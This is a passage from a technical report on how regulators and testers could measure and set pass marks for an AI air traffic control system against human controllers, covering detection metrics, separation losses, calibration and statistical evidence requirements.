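Small trajectory errors do little harm unless they hide a conflict or invent one. Testers therefore sort pairs of aircraft into those that will lose separation if nobody acts and those that will not, and see which ones the detector flags:

sensitivity = conflicts found / all real conflicts

specificity = harmless pairs left alone / all harmless pairs

accuracy = pairs judged correctly / all pairs

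Suppose that 10,000 aircraft pairs include 50 real conflicts. A detector with 98% sensitivity and 99% specificity finds 49 of the conflicts and raises about 100 false alarms among the 9,950 harmless pairs. It judges about 9,900 pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 99.0%. A detector that never warns of anything is useless but has a higher accuracy, 99.5%, because conflicts are so rare that missing all 50 lowers accuracy by only half a percentage point.

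Even the useful detector is right in only 49 of its roughly 149 warnings, or one in three. For nine in ten warnings to be real, it could raise only about five false alarms, which would require a specificity of 99.95%. Controllers who receive two false warnings for every real one may start to ignore them all. Letting the AI system act on the warnings itself avoids that problem, but pilots then get about 100 unnecessary instructions, each of which can create a new conflict.

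A developer can also inflate specificity by counting pairs of aircraft that are hundreds of miles apart. Adding 90,000 such pairs would raise the figure from 99% to 99.9% without removing a single false alarm. Reports should therefore include the numbers of missed conflicts and false alarms per hour of operation and the method used to select pairs. They should also include how early each warning came, because a warning 30 seconds before two aircraft lose separation is of little use to a controller.

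It is also hard to establish which conflicts were real, because controllers resolve them before separation is lost. Recordings of well-controlled traffic therefore contain almost no losses of separation against which to check a detector's predictions. Testers have to simulate what would have happened without the controller's instruction, and the result depends on the simulator. To score the controllers, testers can ask them to mark every pair of aircraft that will need attention within ten minutes. Counting interventions instead would be misleading, because a controller may turn an aircraft that would have passed 6 miles from another just to be careful. There seem to be no public results from 2025 or 2026 that score an AI detector and controllers on the same set of conflicts.

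### When the system states a probability

A detector may say that a pair has a 10% chance of losing separation. Its probabilities are calibrated if, among all the pairs to which it gives 10%, about one in ten would lose separation without intervention. If it gives 10% to 200 pairs and 40 of them would, the true rate is 20% and the detector is dangerously overconfident. To combine such gaps into one figure, testers put predictions into groups and calculate

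calibration error = Σ (*n*/*N*) × |average stated probability − observed frequency|,

where *n* is the number of predictions in a group and *N* the total.

The base-rate problem also affects calibration. In the example with 50 conflicts among 10,000 pairs, a detector that gives every pair a probability of 0.5% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish between them. Good calibration is only useful if the detector also gives high probabilities to some pairs and low ones to most.

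The same applies to ranges. Keane and colleagues want the predictor's 95% ranges to contain the actual value 95% of the time, with a limit on how wide the ranges may be. They also propose a measure that takes in the whole predicted distribution, the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − 1[*x* ≥ *y*])² d*x*.

Here *F*(*x*) is the predicted probability that, for example, the aircraft's height will be at most *x*, *y* is its actual height, and the bracketed term is 1 when *x* is at least *y* and 0 otherwise. If the prediction is a single value with no stated uncertainty, the score equals the absolute error. Keane and colleagues concede that a single score is hard to interpret, so it is mostly useful for comparing predictors, or for comparing climbs with descents.

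There is little published evidence on calibration. *Fast Surrogate Models* plots ranges around its predictions but leaves their calibration to later work. Keane and colleagues compared the twin's simulated distribution of the time 737-800s take to reach the bottom of their descent with the real distribution. The two differed by 31.8 seconds on one standard measure, and the researchers had no fixed threshold for deciding whether that was acceptable. Even similar distributions would not establish calibration, because a simulator can produce the right mix of fast and slow descents but assign them to the wrong flights.

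Controllers rarely state probabilities at work. Testers could ask for them in an exercise, but each controller would give only a few dozen answers, many of them round numbers. Opposite errors can also cancel out in an overall calibration figure, for example if a system is overconfident about climbing aircraft and underconfident about level ones.

### Losses of separation and their severity

A loss of separation is the most direct evidence that a controller's decisions failed. Software can detect one by checking every pair of aircraft against the separation minimum at each radar update. Testers should count the whole encounter as one loss, however many updates it lasts, and divide by exposure:

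loss rate = losses of separation / flight hours.

They can apply this rule unchanged to recordings of human controllers. In both cases someone has to examine the cause, since a pilot may have climbed without a clearance. The rules for assigning blame must be the same for people and software.

Human controllers sometimes fail to resolve conflicts, even in simple tests. In *Learning Uncertainty Parameters for Assistance in Conflict Resolution* (2023), Degaugue, Guleria and colleagues had six French controllers solve conflicts between two level aircraft in a simulated Singaporean sector. In 7 of the 409 exercises analysed, a conflict remained after the controller's instruction. The controllers were working in a foreign sector and giving orders by mouse, so this is not a normal human error rate. Still, it suggests that testers should give people the same exercises as the AI rather than assume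 they would score perfectly.

The loss rate treats a pass at 4.9 miles like one at half a mile. A simple severity measure is the fraction of the minimum that remained at the worst moment:

remaining separation = the larger of (horizontal distance / 5 miles) and (vertical distance / 1,000 feet).

Two aircraft at the same height that pass 4.9 miles apart have 0.98 of the required separation left. If they pass half a mile apart with 300 feet between their heights, they have 0.3 left. The fraction still leaves out how fast the aircraft were closing and whether the controller had noticed them. Two encounters may both end at 0.8, one because the controller turned an aircraft in time and the other because the wind happened to push them apart.

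Losses of separation are also so rare that a test may contain none. The pass mark should set how much traffic a test without losses has to cover.

### Why a clean run can be unsafe

In the crossing described earlier, slowing the northbound aircraft to 390 knots would make the two aircraft pass 5.6 miles apart. If it flew at just over 396 knots, they would pass exactly 5 miles apart, so the plan has a margin of about 6 knots.

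Suppose the aircraft's actual speed varies around 390 knots with a standard deviation of 5 knots, making it fast enough to cause a loss of separation in about 11% of such crossings. An AI system that handled this crossing ten times by slowing the aircraft, and never checked again, would still have a 31% chance of finishing without a loss. If it did, its test record would look the same as that of a system that descended the aircraft by 1,000 feet each time, although only the second system ensured separation.

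British trainee controllers learn to ensure separation, not merely maintain it. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* applies the same standard to software, and its assessors marked two AI agents unsatisfactory on safety even though neither had lost separation. Meeting this standard requires evidence about what would have happened under other conditions, which a single run cannot provide.

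A simulator can. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, describe Mallard, an agent that simulates its plans before issuing a clearance. It tries expected conditions, different winds and slow pilot responses. It also tries a loss of communication in which every aircraft follows its last clearance for 15 minutes. Mallard is supposed to accept a plan only if the aircraft stay apart in every case. So far its developers have tried it only in simplified scenarios, but testers could use the same procedure to score any controller:

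ensured share = clearances that keep separation in every simulated variation / all clearances tested.

For the human score, they would replay each controller's clearances through the same variations.

The result depends on how much variation the testers include. The slowed aircraft passes if they include too little, and almost nothing passes if they include too much. Controllers' own habits give some idea of how much is reasonable. Degaugue and colleagues found that the turns their six controllers chose were best explained by an allowance of about 2% for speed and, depending on the controller, 47 to 115 seconds for the pilot's reaction. These are inferred margins, not measured pilot delays, and some of the 115 seconds may reflect other worries. Still, a test that allowed every pilot only ten seconds to respond would leave a much smaller margin than these controllers did.

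Testers should also avoid scoring an agent with the simulator it uses to plan. If the simulator's wind model is wrong, the agent will plan for winds that don't exist, and its score won't reveal the error.

### Distance, instructions and the next sector

A system could ensure separation by keeping every aircraft 30 miles from the next, so testers need to measure what its decisions cost. The simplest measure is extra distance:

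extra distance = (distance flown − reference distance) / reference distance.

An aircraft that turns 20 degrees off its route for 20 miles and then returns at the same angle flies 40 miles instead of 37.6, or 6% farther. Extra distance should be measured against the route the flight could have taken without other traffic, and that route must be the same for the AI system and the human. Distance also doesn't account for height, so NATS uses a three-dimensional inefficiency score, 3Di, which Pepper and colleagues include among the twin's metrics along with fuel. Keane and colleagues note that the twin estimates fuel from BADA because actual consumption is unavailable, so a small fuel saving may lie within the model's error.

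Efficiency measures favor plans with smaller safety margins. In the crossing above, slowing the aircraft probably uses less fuel than descending it, so a comparison based only on fuel would rank the less safe plan higher. Testers should compare distance flown and fuel use only among plans that ensure separation.

Instructions per flight are easy to count, and the count matters because pilots can misunderstand any instruction. Kent and colleagues report that agents trained by trial and error often make constant small adjustments to heading or speed, which would overload pilots and make no sense over the radio. Developers can lower the count by bundling these adjustments into single instructions. However, giving fewer instructions does not always show skill. *Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making Consistency and Consensus in Conflict Solution Performance* (Westin, Hilburn and Borst, 2015)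 reports a simulation in which experienced controllers intervened an average of 19.5 times per scenario and trainees 16.8 times.

A controller can also make a sector look safe and efficient by passing its problems on. Keane and colleagues check whether each aircraft leaves at the agreed height and close enough to the agreed point, and how long aircraft spend outside the sector before they are due to leave it:

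coordination compliance = flights that leave as agreed / all flights leaving.

Even with perfect compliance, the next sector can receive three aircraft at the same point within two minutes. Kent and colleagues also warn that solving one conflict can create a worse one downstream. To detect this, testers can continue the simulation for 15 minutes beyond the boundary, with the next sector taking no action, and count the conflicts there. They should do the same after a human has controlled the traffic, because some of those conflicts would occur whatever anyone did.

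### Giving the same answer twice

If a controller sees the same traffic several times, testers can compare every pair of answers:

agreement = matching pairs of answers / all pairs of answers.

Four repetitions give six pairs. A controller who moves the same aircraft each time scores 6/6, and one who moves each of the two aircraft twice scores 2/6.

Westin and colleagues ran this test with nine trainees and five experienced controllers. Each person faced the same right-angled conflict four times, sometimes mirrored and hidden among other scenarios so that nobody would recognise it. Eight of the 14 moved each of the two aircraft twice, and only three moved the same one every time. But eight people always made the same aircraft pass behind the other, whichever one they moved. The researchers identified four kinds of consistency, and all 14 participants showed at least one. A tester who picks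 the definition after seeing the answers can therefore make almost anyone look consistent.

Controllers don't always accept their own earlier answers. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn cite a previous project in which a decision aid replayed controllers' own solutions to them as advice, and the controllers rejected almost a quarter. They may have changed their minds, but Westin and colleagues point out that they also believed the solutions came from a machine. The figure therefore mixes inconsistency with distrust of automation.

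Different controllers often agree on simple conflicts. Degaugue and colleagues compared 433 pairs of answers to 119 exercises and found that both controllers had turned the same aircraft in the same direction 84% of the time. But when four or more controllers solved an exercise, they all made the same choice only 43% to 60% of the time, depending on the size of the group. Those percentages come from just 24 exercises, and larger groups are bound to agree unanimously less often, so the figures for pairs are easier to compare. Neither measure accounts for when the controllers acted or how far they turned the aircraft.

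The researchers also compared the controllers with an automatic solver. It matched their choices 62% of the time when it ignored uncertainty and 77% when it used the margins inferred from the group. No solver could match every controller all the time, because the controllers don't all agree with one another, so 84% is a more sensible yardstick than 100%. A solver's choice is also not necessarily worse because it differs from a controller's. Agreement with people may make a system easier to supervise, but it doesn't show that the system is safe.

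People also differ in how they judge a controller's performance. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing*, at least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 recorded runs. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. This agreement is far above chance, and the instructors were as consistent about AI agents as about trainees. But it is too low for a permit to depend on one instructor's score.

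For many AI systems, repeating exactly the same traffic is a poor test, because a deterministic program will always give the same answer. Testers should make changes smaller than the normal errors in the data, such as 0.1 miles in position or 2 knots in speed, and calculate

flip rate = altered runs in which the clearance changes / all altered runs.

A change in the system's answer is harmless if turning either aircraft would work equally well and a tiny difference in the traffic decides which one the system picks. A change matters when one of the answers fails to ensure separation, or when the system reverses a clearance that a pilot is already following. Human controllers can take the altered tests too, but evaluators have to subtract the controllers' ordinary variation from the result. If a controller gives different answers to identical traffic a quarter of the time, a 25% flip rate on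 the altered tests doesn't show that the controller is sensitive to small changes.

High consistency also carries a risk. Suppose that 20 sectors meet the same unusual wind on the same day, and that each human controller has an independent 1% chance of mishandling it. The chance that three or more of them mishandle it is about 0.1%. Suppose instead that one AI system runs all 20 sectors and mishandles 0.5% of unusual winds, but makes the same error in every sector when it does. Its average error rate is half that of the human controllers, yet there is a 0.5% chance that all 20 sectors go wrong at once. Neighbouring sectors usually help each other when one is in trouble, but here they would all have the same problem.

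Sectors that use the same software can make the same error at the same time. Human errors aren't fully independent either, since controllers share training, procedures and displays. An error that software always repeats is also easier to reproduce and fix than an occasional human lapse. Testers can measure the risk of shared failures by giving several sectors the same situation and comparing how often they fail together with how often they would if their failures were independent.

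### How quickly the answer arrives

Response involves several events, and testers should record the time of each: when the conflict becomes detectable, when the controller issues the clearance, when the pilot reads it back and when the aircraft starts to manoeuvre. "Detectable" needs a definition that is the same for everyone, such as the moment when a reference predictor, using only the data available at the time, first puts the chance of a loss above 10%. Then

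decision time = time of clearance − time when the conflict became detectable

time in hand = predicted time of the loss − time when the aircraft reaches its safe height or course.

In the crossing example, separation would fall below 5 miles after about 7.3 minutes. If the controller orders the descent after 40 seconds, the pilot completes the readback at 50 seconds and the aircraft starts down at 65 seconds, it is level at 34,000 feet by about 125 seconds. That is more than five minutes before separation would fall below the 5-mile limit. An AI system that gave the same order after 2 seconds would add 38 seconds to an already ample margin.

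Human decision times are hard to interpret because a controller may have spotted the conflict at once and chosen to wait and see how it developed. Westin and colleagues found that trainees and experienced controllers intervened after almost the same average time (53.0 and 53.4 seconds), in a simulator that ran at twice normal speed and predicted a loss of separation after 104 seconds. Individual interventions ranged from 23 to 80 seconds after the start. The simulator turned the two aircraft amber at 44 seconds and sounded an alarm at 74, and roughly nine in ten interventions fell between the two, so the times may partly reflect when the warning appeared. Eight participants acted within the same 15-second window in all four repetitions, while the times of the other six varied by 22 to 35 seconds.

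Average response times also leave out conflicts that never got a response. A system that responds to 98 conflicts in two seconds each and misses two others has an average response time of two seconds. Testers should list the unanswered conflicts separately and report the slowest responses, for both human controllers and software.

A fast answer may be a poor plan because early predictions are less certain. Suppose a predictor expects two aircraft at the same height to pass 7 miles apart in 15 minutes, with a standard deviation of 3 miles. The chance of a loss of separation is then about 25%. A system built to answer quickly might turn one of the aircraft, although most of the time the turn would be unnecessary. If the error shrinks in proportion to the time left, the standard deviation will be 1 mile five minutes before they pass. If the predictor still expects 7 miles at that point, the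 chance of a loss is only about 2%.

A system can also be faster because it checks less. Mallard is designed to treat each conflict as a problem between two aircraft, but to simulate the whole sector again after each proposed solution in case a third aircraft is in the way. A system that skipped this simulation would answer sooner but would occasionally send an aircraft into a new conflict. A regulator should therefore give no extra credit for speed once a system is fast enough for every manoeuvre to start in good time.

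### Which results can block a permission

Keane and colleagues would expect an AI agent to maintain the separation minimum at all times, and would judge it on the other measures by whether it matches experienced controllers. They also suggest weighting some measures, based partly on controllers' advice. Weights make sense for choosing between two safe plans, but a weighted total would let fuel savings make up for missed conflicts. A regulator could avoid this by refusing authority to any agent that does badly enough on certain measures, whatever its other scores.

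| Measure | Can it veto a permission? | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory error | No; its effects appear as missed conflicts and false alarms | The look-ahead time at which the system can plan |
| Missed conflicts | Yes | Use in the kinds of traffic tested |
| False alarms | Only if the needless instructions create danger or overload pilots | Practical value |
| Calibration | Yes, if the system relies on its probabilities to decide when to act or call a person | Using those probabilities to set margins |
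| Losses of separation and their severity | Yes | Little, if the test was short |
| Ensured separation | Yes, if failures recur | The claim that a clean record was not luck |
| Extra distance and fuel | No | The economic case, among plans that are already safe |
| Number of instructions | Only if pilots can't keep up | Workable communication with pilots |
| Effects on the next sector | Yes, if the system exports conflicts | Use beside sectors run by people |
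| Agreement with controllers | No | Easier supervision |
| Stability under small changes | Yes, if a small change produces an unsafe clearance | Applying test results to similar traffic |
| Shared errors across sectors | Yes, for use in several sectors at once | Expansion beyond the first sector |
| Response time | Yes, if manoeuvres start too late | Nothing more once every manoeuvre starts in good time |

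## Setting the pass mark: which humans, which accident rate, how much evidence

A regulator cannot refuse a system for missing conflicts or losing separation until it has decided how many such failures are too many. The pass mark records that decision and specifies which human controllers the system has to match, the rate of accidents or losses of separation it must stay below, the amount of traffic in the test, and how confident the regulator wants to be in the result.

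The regulator has to set the comparison group, the accident rate and the amount of evidence required before the trial, because afterwards everyone will know which choices favour them. Suppose an AI system is no better than any of six groups of controllers, and each comparison has a 5% chance of showing an advantage by luck. If the six comparisons were independent, at least one would favour the system 26% of the time. Because they all use the same AI results, the real chance is between 5% and 26%, so a developer who can pick the comparison afterwards still has better odds than the official 5%.

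Repeated attempts make it easier to pass by luck. A good test should pass a system whose loss rate is exactly at the limit only 5% of the time. But if the developer can make cosmetic changes after each failure and try again, that system has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The test rules therefore have to limit the number of attempts or require more evidence after each failure.

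### Which people the system has to match

Researchers have so far tested AI agents mainly against the standard for trainees. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* describes the exam at the end of the five-month basic course at NATS. Instructors grade each skill on a four-step scale, and a certified assessor reads their reports and decides whether the candidate is satisfactory. No fixed score guarantees a pass. Candidates must be satisfactory in every skill. They will seldom fail for a small isolated error, but may fail for a pattern of errors.

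The exam already exists and follows legal requirements for training people. But it comes very early in training. Pepper and colleagues compare the agents' trials to trainees' first simulator exams, and a person who passes gets more training, not a licence. The exam is also short, with three runs of 30 minutes. If each run averages ten aircraft, that is 15 flight hours, and a result with no losses rules out only loss rates above about one every five flight hours (calculated below). The exam is more informative about people than about software, because a training college can see how earlier trainees with similar marks turned out, and no one has such a record for software.

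The average licensed controller seems a more natural choice, since that is roughly the service airlines get now. But an average can mislead if a few people make most of the errors. Suppose 90 controllers lose separation 0.5 times per 100,000 flight hours and ten others 5.5 times. If they all work the same hours, the average is 1.0. An AI system with a rate of 0.9 would reduce the total number of losses, but its rate would be nearly twice that of nine out of ten controllers. A regulator might reasonably accept this trade-off, provided it understands it.

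The pass mark could instead be the best controller's performance, on the grounds that a service provider can copy software to every sector and should copy only something excellent. But the best controller is hard to identify. If 100 equally skilled controllers each expect one loss of separation in ten years, about 37 of them will have none, purely by luck. Requiring the system to match the best controller would also rule out one that is better than average but not as good as the best, even though using it would make most shifts safer.

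In the night sector, the system would replace a controller who works alone and is probably tired. Light traffic doesn't necessarily help. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Guidance Material (GM) to Part-ATS* (2017) includes light traffic in its discussion of stress, because some controllers find it an effort to stay vigilant when little is happening. A tired controller is therefore a realistic comparison, but the service provider writes the rosters. If it allows too few breaks, its controllers do worse and the AI system gets a lower pass mark. The comparison should use night controllers who have had proper rest.

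Where two controllers share a sector, the second may catch what the first misses. If each misses 1 conflict in 100 and their misses are independent, both will miss only 1 in 10,000. But they look at the same radar picture and discuss the same plan, so they can make the same mistake. If a tenth of each controller's misses have a cause that makes the other miss too, the pair will miss about 1 in 900. A system that would replace a team has to match the team, because comparing it with one person would make it look better than it is. For a sector that one person runs at night, a two-person standard would be stricter than the present service.

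The last candidate is a controller who uses the same AI system as an adviser and approves or rejects each clearance. This is often the fairest comparison, because a system good enough to be considered for legal autonomy could also give advice. Comparing the AI with unaided controllers would mix the benefit of having the system with the effect of removing human approval, and the legal decision is only about whether to remove that approval.

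Suppose unaided controllers would issue 200 unsafe clearances in a million, and the AI system alone would issue 100. Controllers who check the system's advice stop 60 of those 100, but they also replace 1,000 good suggestions with their own clearances, 20 of which are unsafe. That leaves 60 unsafe clearances in total. The system alone is unsafe half as often as unaided controllers, but removing human approval would still raise the number of unsafe clearances from 60 to 100.

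The controllers' approval could instead do more harm than good. If they stop only 10 of the 100 and add 20 of their own, the total rises to 110. In Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?*, Shem Malmquist, a flight instructor and Boeing 777 pilot, describes how this can happen: "If you start depending on automation, you lower your guard." Testers should therefore use controllers who have worked with the adviser for months, since people who first used it that morning will probably check it much more carefully.

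In general, the AI system should be compared with whatever would happen if the regulator refused permission. That would be a controller working without the system if the provider would not buy it just for advice, or if controllers could not review its suggestions quickly enough. If the provider cannot find enough night staff, the alternative may be to close the sector and send flights on longer routes around it.

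### What official records reveal about human errors

To set a limit on losses of separation, it would help to know how often controllers lose separation now. Official European figures are of limited use for this. EASA counted 34,460 records of occurrences involving air traffic management and air navigation services in its member states for 2019 to 2023. Reporters or investigators had identified human factors as contributing in 2,453 of them (7%), including one accident and 36 serious incidents.

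Those counts cover every kind of occurrence, and they do not give a rate without the number of flight hours. The agency extracted the data on 15 April 2023, so most of the final year is missing, and the period includes the pandemic, when there was much less traffic. Its category for actual or potential airborne collisions includes separation-related occurrences whatever their cause, including pilot error. There seems to be no official public rate of losses of separation per flight hour for quiet upper sectors at night, which is the figure needed for the example.

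Reporting is also incomplete. EASA lists underreporting among the reasons a risk estimate may be uncertain, and this matters especially when comparing a system that logs everything with people who file reports. Suppose controllers lose separation 20 times per million flight hours but report only half the cases, so their official rate is 10. An AI system with 12 losses per million hours, all logged, would appear 20% worse than the controllers although it is 40% better. The provider can avoid this by running the same detection software on old radar recordings from the same sector and on the AI system's own traffic.

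### As good as people, or a fixed target

A pass mark can be relative, requiring the system to do at least as well as people, or absolute, setting a target level of safety that stays the same regardless of how well people do. Both have flaws, and an absolute mark can pass a system that is worse than controllers or fail one that is better. Suppose the target is one loss of separation per 100,000 flight hours. If controllers have one per million hours, a system with one per 200,000 meets the target but is five times worse than the people it replaces. If controllers have one per 50,000, a system with one per 80,000 fails the target although it would prevent more than a third of the losses of separation.

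European rules once relied on the absolute approach alone. *L’application du règlement d’exécution (UE) 2017/373 IR ATM/ANS* (Plateaux, 2020), a technical note from the French civil aviation authority, explains how Regulation 2017/373 changed this when it took effect in January 2020. Previously, a provider that changed its equipment or procedures only had to meet fixed objectives, even if safety fell. Providers must now set safety criteria that, if met, indicate that people, procedures and equipment together will be as safe as before the change. This requirement applies to replacing a controller's decisions with software.

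While EASA was drafting the rule, service providers objected that no existing method could measure the level of safety objectively, so no one could show that it had not fallen. They also pointed out that a baseline measured before the change may rest on assumptions that no longer hold afterwards. DSNA, the French service provider, called the idea academic and impossible to measure.

EASA kept the requirement and added that the criteria, taken together, must ensure that the change does not create an unacceptable risk. It also allowed exceptions. A provider can justify a temporary reduction in safety if later improvements will offset it, or a permanent one if it has "other beneficial consequences". EASA explained that some changes might raise the risk slightly and still fit within the whole service's risk budget. A provider could try to use the second exception for an AI system that was slightly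 less safe but saved a lot of fuel or kept a sector open.

The providers' objection is weaker for a trial in which people and software control the same simulated traffic. Testers can then measure the difference between them without knowing the true accident rate of either, and a simulator that makes the traffic too easy will make both look safer than they are. But the comparison only helps with errors that both can make. If the AI system fails on a corrupted data message that a person would ignore, and the simulator never sends one, testers will miss the problem.

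Plateaux concludes that providers have to satisfy both the relative and the absolute requirement. A purely relative argument may be enough in simple cases, where the change brings no new risk and the old service was safe enough. It probably won't be enough if the change introduces new risks or the old level of safety is uncertain. An AI controller has both problems, because it can make the same mistake in many sectors at once and the human accident rate is uncertain. The note has no legal force of its own, but its reading makes sense here because the relative test protects the public from a worse service and the absolute test covers dangers that the old service never had.

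### What the figure of 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ means

The most often quoted European target is 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ accidents "caused by" air traffic management (ATM) per flight hour, or about one in 65 million hours. It comes from EUROCONTROL's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in ATM* (2001), known as ESARR 4, but the original text limits the chance of "ATM directly contributing to an accident" and counts only accidents to aircraft that carry passengers or cargo commercially.

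Air traffic management (ATM) contributes directly to an accident if at least one ATM event was in the causal chain and the accident would not have happened without it. The event need not be the only or main cause. The Überlingen collision would almost certainly count, because the controller's instruction to descend was part of the chain. Accidents include mid-air collisions, collisions on the ground, and even a serious injury to a passenger, for example when one aircraft swerves to avoid another.

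The target covers the overall performance of ATM in Europe and in each country. EUROCONTROL warns that it does not apply directly to individual hazards, and that users would need a method for dividing it among the parts of the system. A regulator therefore cannot give the whole allowance to an AI system for one sector, because it also has to cover towers, approach control, radar and the remaining human staff. If the regulator gave a tenth of it to automated separation decisions, the limit for those decisions would be 1.55 × 10⁻⁹. The target is also less precise than its three significant figures suggest, since EUROCONTROL calls it a "quantified order of magnitude".

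ESARR 4 sets no limit for losses of separation, because it left the limits for less serious events blank until states had collected enough data. It does grade these losses by severity. Losing more than half the separation minimum without anyone in full control of the situation is a serious incident. A smaller loss from which the controller can fully recover is a significant incident, the less severe grade.

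The 2001 target is now best treated as an influential benchmark, not as a universal legal limit for new systems. Seychell, in *Quick Brief* (winter 2018–2019), explains that Regulation 2017/373 no longer mandates a common severity scheme and replaces safety objectives with safety criteria, though providers still need their own severity scheme for risk analysis. The rule on safety criteria, as Plateaux quotes it, contains no accident rate, and he refers to an absolute objective that the provider defines in its own safety management system. An undated reference page, *Quantitative Safety Levels*, still describes European states and service providers as using the 2001 figure to derive their own targets.

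### The rule of three

How much traffic would a system have to handle to show that it meets such a target? Suppose accidents happen independently at a constant rate of *λ* per flight hour. The chance of having none in *n* hours is

P(no accidents) = e^(−*λn*).

This chance falls to 5% when *λn* = ln 20, which is about 3. If the true rate were above 3/*n*, *n* hours with no events would therefore happen less than 5% of the time. So after no events in *n* hours, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

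For the 2001 target, *n* = 3 / (1.55 × 10⁻⁸), or about 194 million flight hours without an accident to which the system contributed. The night sector produces 14,600 flight hours a year, so reaching that total would take about 13,000 years. Even all of Europe's traffic, at roughly 10 million flights a year averaging an hour and a half, would need about 13 years.

Losses of separation are more common than accidents, so a limit on them is easier to test. The table uses an illustrative limit of one per 100,000 flight hours, a stricter limit, and a looser one. If losses occur during the test, the system can still pass, but it needs more flight hours to do so.

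| Limit per flight hour | Events in the test | Flight hours needed | Years of the night sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ (accidents) | 0 | 194 million | 13,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 (losses of separation) | 0 | 300,000 | 20 |
| 1 in 100,000 (losses of separation) | 1 | 474,000 | 32 |
| 1 in 100,000 (losses of separation) | 2 | 630,000 | 43 |
| 1 in 10,000 (losses of separation) | 0 | 30,000 | 2 |

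Twenty years is too long for a trial, and longer than most software lasts. The test would also fail many good systems. A system with half the permitted loss rate would have only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 hours without a loss. To have a 90% chance, its loss rate would have to be about 1/28 of the limit. Allowing one or two losses would give a good system a better chance of passing, but the regulator would have to decide this in advance and require the extra hours.

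Evidence takes longer to collect in a narrower operating domain. Suppose the developer cuts the night sector's hours to 01:00 to 04:00 to avoid the busier ends of the night. With the same average of 8 aircraft, the sector now produces 8,760 flight hours a year, and 300,000 hours take 34 years. The system would probably be safer in those hours because the traffic is easier. Widening the domain to twenty similar sectors would produce 300,000 hours in about a year, but if the hours come from live operation, the regulator has to let the system into all twenty before it has enough evidence to justify using it in any of them.

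Nobody tests human controllers this way either. A controller who works for 30 years could not demonstrate an accident rate of 1.55 × 10⁻⁸, so regulators rely on what they know about training, procedures and the long record of other controllers. ESARR 4 also allows a mix of statistics, modelling and professional judgement as long as it gives "a good enough level of assurance". The figure of 13,000 years shows that operating experience alone will never prove that a system meets the target, but that is no reason to drop the target, because regulators can also use other kinds of evidence.

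### How much worse is still acceptable

Comparing an AI system with human controllers requires a margin, because no finite test can prove that two loss rates are exactly equal. Medical researchers have the same problem when they test whether a cheaper drug works as well as the standard one. They choose a non-inferiority margin, the largest disadvantage they would tolerate, and the new drug passes only if the data rule out anything worse. With a margin of 1.5, for example, an AI system would pass if the 95% upper bound on its loss rate was less than 1.5 times the controllers' rate.

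This is much stricter than requiring a test to find "no significant difference". If the AI system loses separation three times in 50,000 flight hours and controllers lose it once in the same amount of traffic, the difference is not statistically significant, since two equally safe controllers would often differ by that much. But the 95% upper bound on the ratio of the AI system's rate to the controllers' rate is about 77. A small test can easily miss a large difference, so a developer who wants to find no difference has a reason to keep the test small.

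If people and software are equally safe, the number of losses needed on each side for an 80% chance of passing is roughly

losses per side = 2 × (2.49 / ln *M*)²,

where *M* is the margin. A margin of 2 takes about 26 losses on each side, 1.5 takes 75, and 1.25 takes nearly 250. At one loss per 100,000 flight hours, 75 losses require 7.5 million hours each for the system and the controllers, or more than 500 years of the night sector. Showing that a system is about as good as people therefore takes even more traffic than showing that it meets a fixed limit on losses.

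The margin is a judgement about acceptable risk. A ratio of 1.5 would let the regulator approve a system that causes almost 50% more losses than the present service, and the regulator would have to justify that with some benefit. A ratio below 1 would require the system to be clearly better than people. That might be appropriate for permission to act without human approval, since a mistake in setting the margin could spread to many sectors.

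The test must also be hard enough to tell good controllers from bad ones. If four aircraft cross a sector on separate routes, almost any controller will look as good as the best. Testers can check the difficulty by also testing a deliberately weakened version of the system, such as one that ignores the wind. If the weakened version passes too, a pass is very weak evidence that the full system controls traffic well.

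### Milder events as evidence

Losses of separation are rare, but less serious forms of unsafe control are much more common. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing* reports that Hawk, one of the AI agents that failed on safety without losing separation, issued one unsafe clearance and failed six times to ensure separation. If controllers fail to ensure separation in 1 clearance out of 100, 7,500 clearances will produce the 75 failures that a margin of 1.5 requires. A simulator can produce that many clearances in days.

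EASA calls such measures proxies, and its examples include the share of readback errors and the false alert rate. A provider may use a proxy as a safety criterion only if it can justify a causal link between the proxy and the harm, measure the proxy with adequate certainty, and show that the proxy is independent enough of the others to treat separately. The provider must establish that more of the proxy means more accidents, but not how many more. EASA acknowledges that proxies make it impossible to express risk in one uniform measure.

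Judging an AI system by its losses of separation also assumes that they lead to near-collisions as often as human controllers' losses do, which may not be true. Suppose 1 in 1,000 human losses of separation turns into a near-collision, because a controller usually notices and turns one of the aircraft. An AI system that loses separation may never have detected the conflict, so 1 in 50 of its losses might become near-collisions. With a tenth as many losses as human controllers, it would still have twice as many near-collisions. Testers therefore have to continue simulations after separation is lost, until the outcome is known, and compare how often the AI system and human controllers recover.

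### Simulating rare encounters more often

Testers can also simulate dangerous situations far more often than they occur and then correct for this. They estimate

accident rate = Σ (frequency of each encounter type per flight hour × share of its simulations that end in an accident).

Suppose a difficult encounter occurs once in 100,000 flight hours. Testers run it 10,000 times and the system fails 20 times (0.2%). This encounter then contributes 0.002 × 0.00001, or 2 × 10⁻⁸, accidents per flight hour. Ordinary traffic would take a billion flight hours to produce 20 such failures.

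Engineers have long tested collision-avoidance systems this way. They have run ACAS X, an upgraded version of TCAS, through millions of simulated near misses, according to Scientific American. Most real flights never come near another aircraft, so simulating near misses focuses the test on the few moments when the system matters.

The calculated accident rate is only as accurate as the encounter frequencies used to compute it. If the encounter in the example really happens once in 10,000 flight hours, the true accident rate is ten times the calculated one. The sum also omits any encounter type that nobody thought of, however often it occurs.

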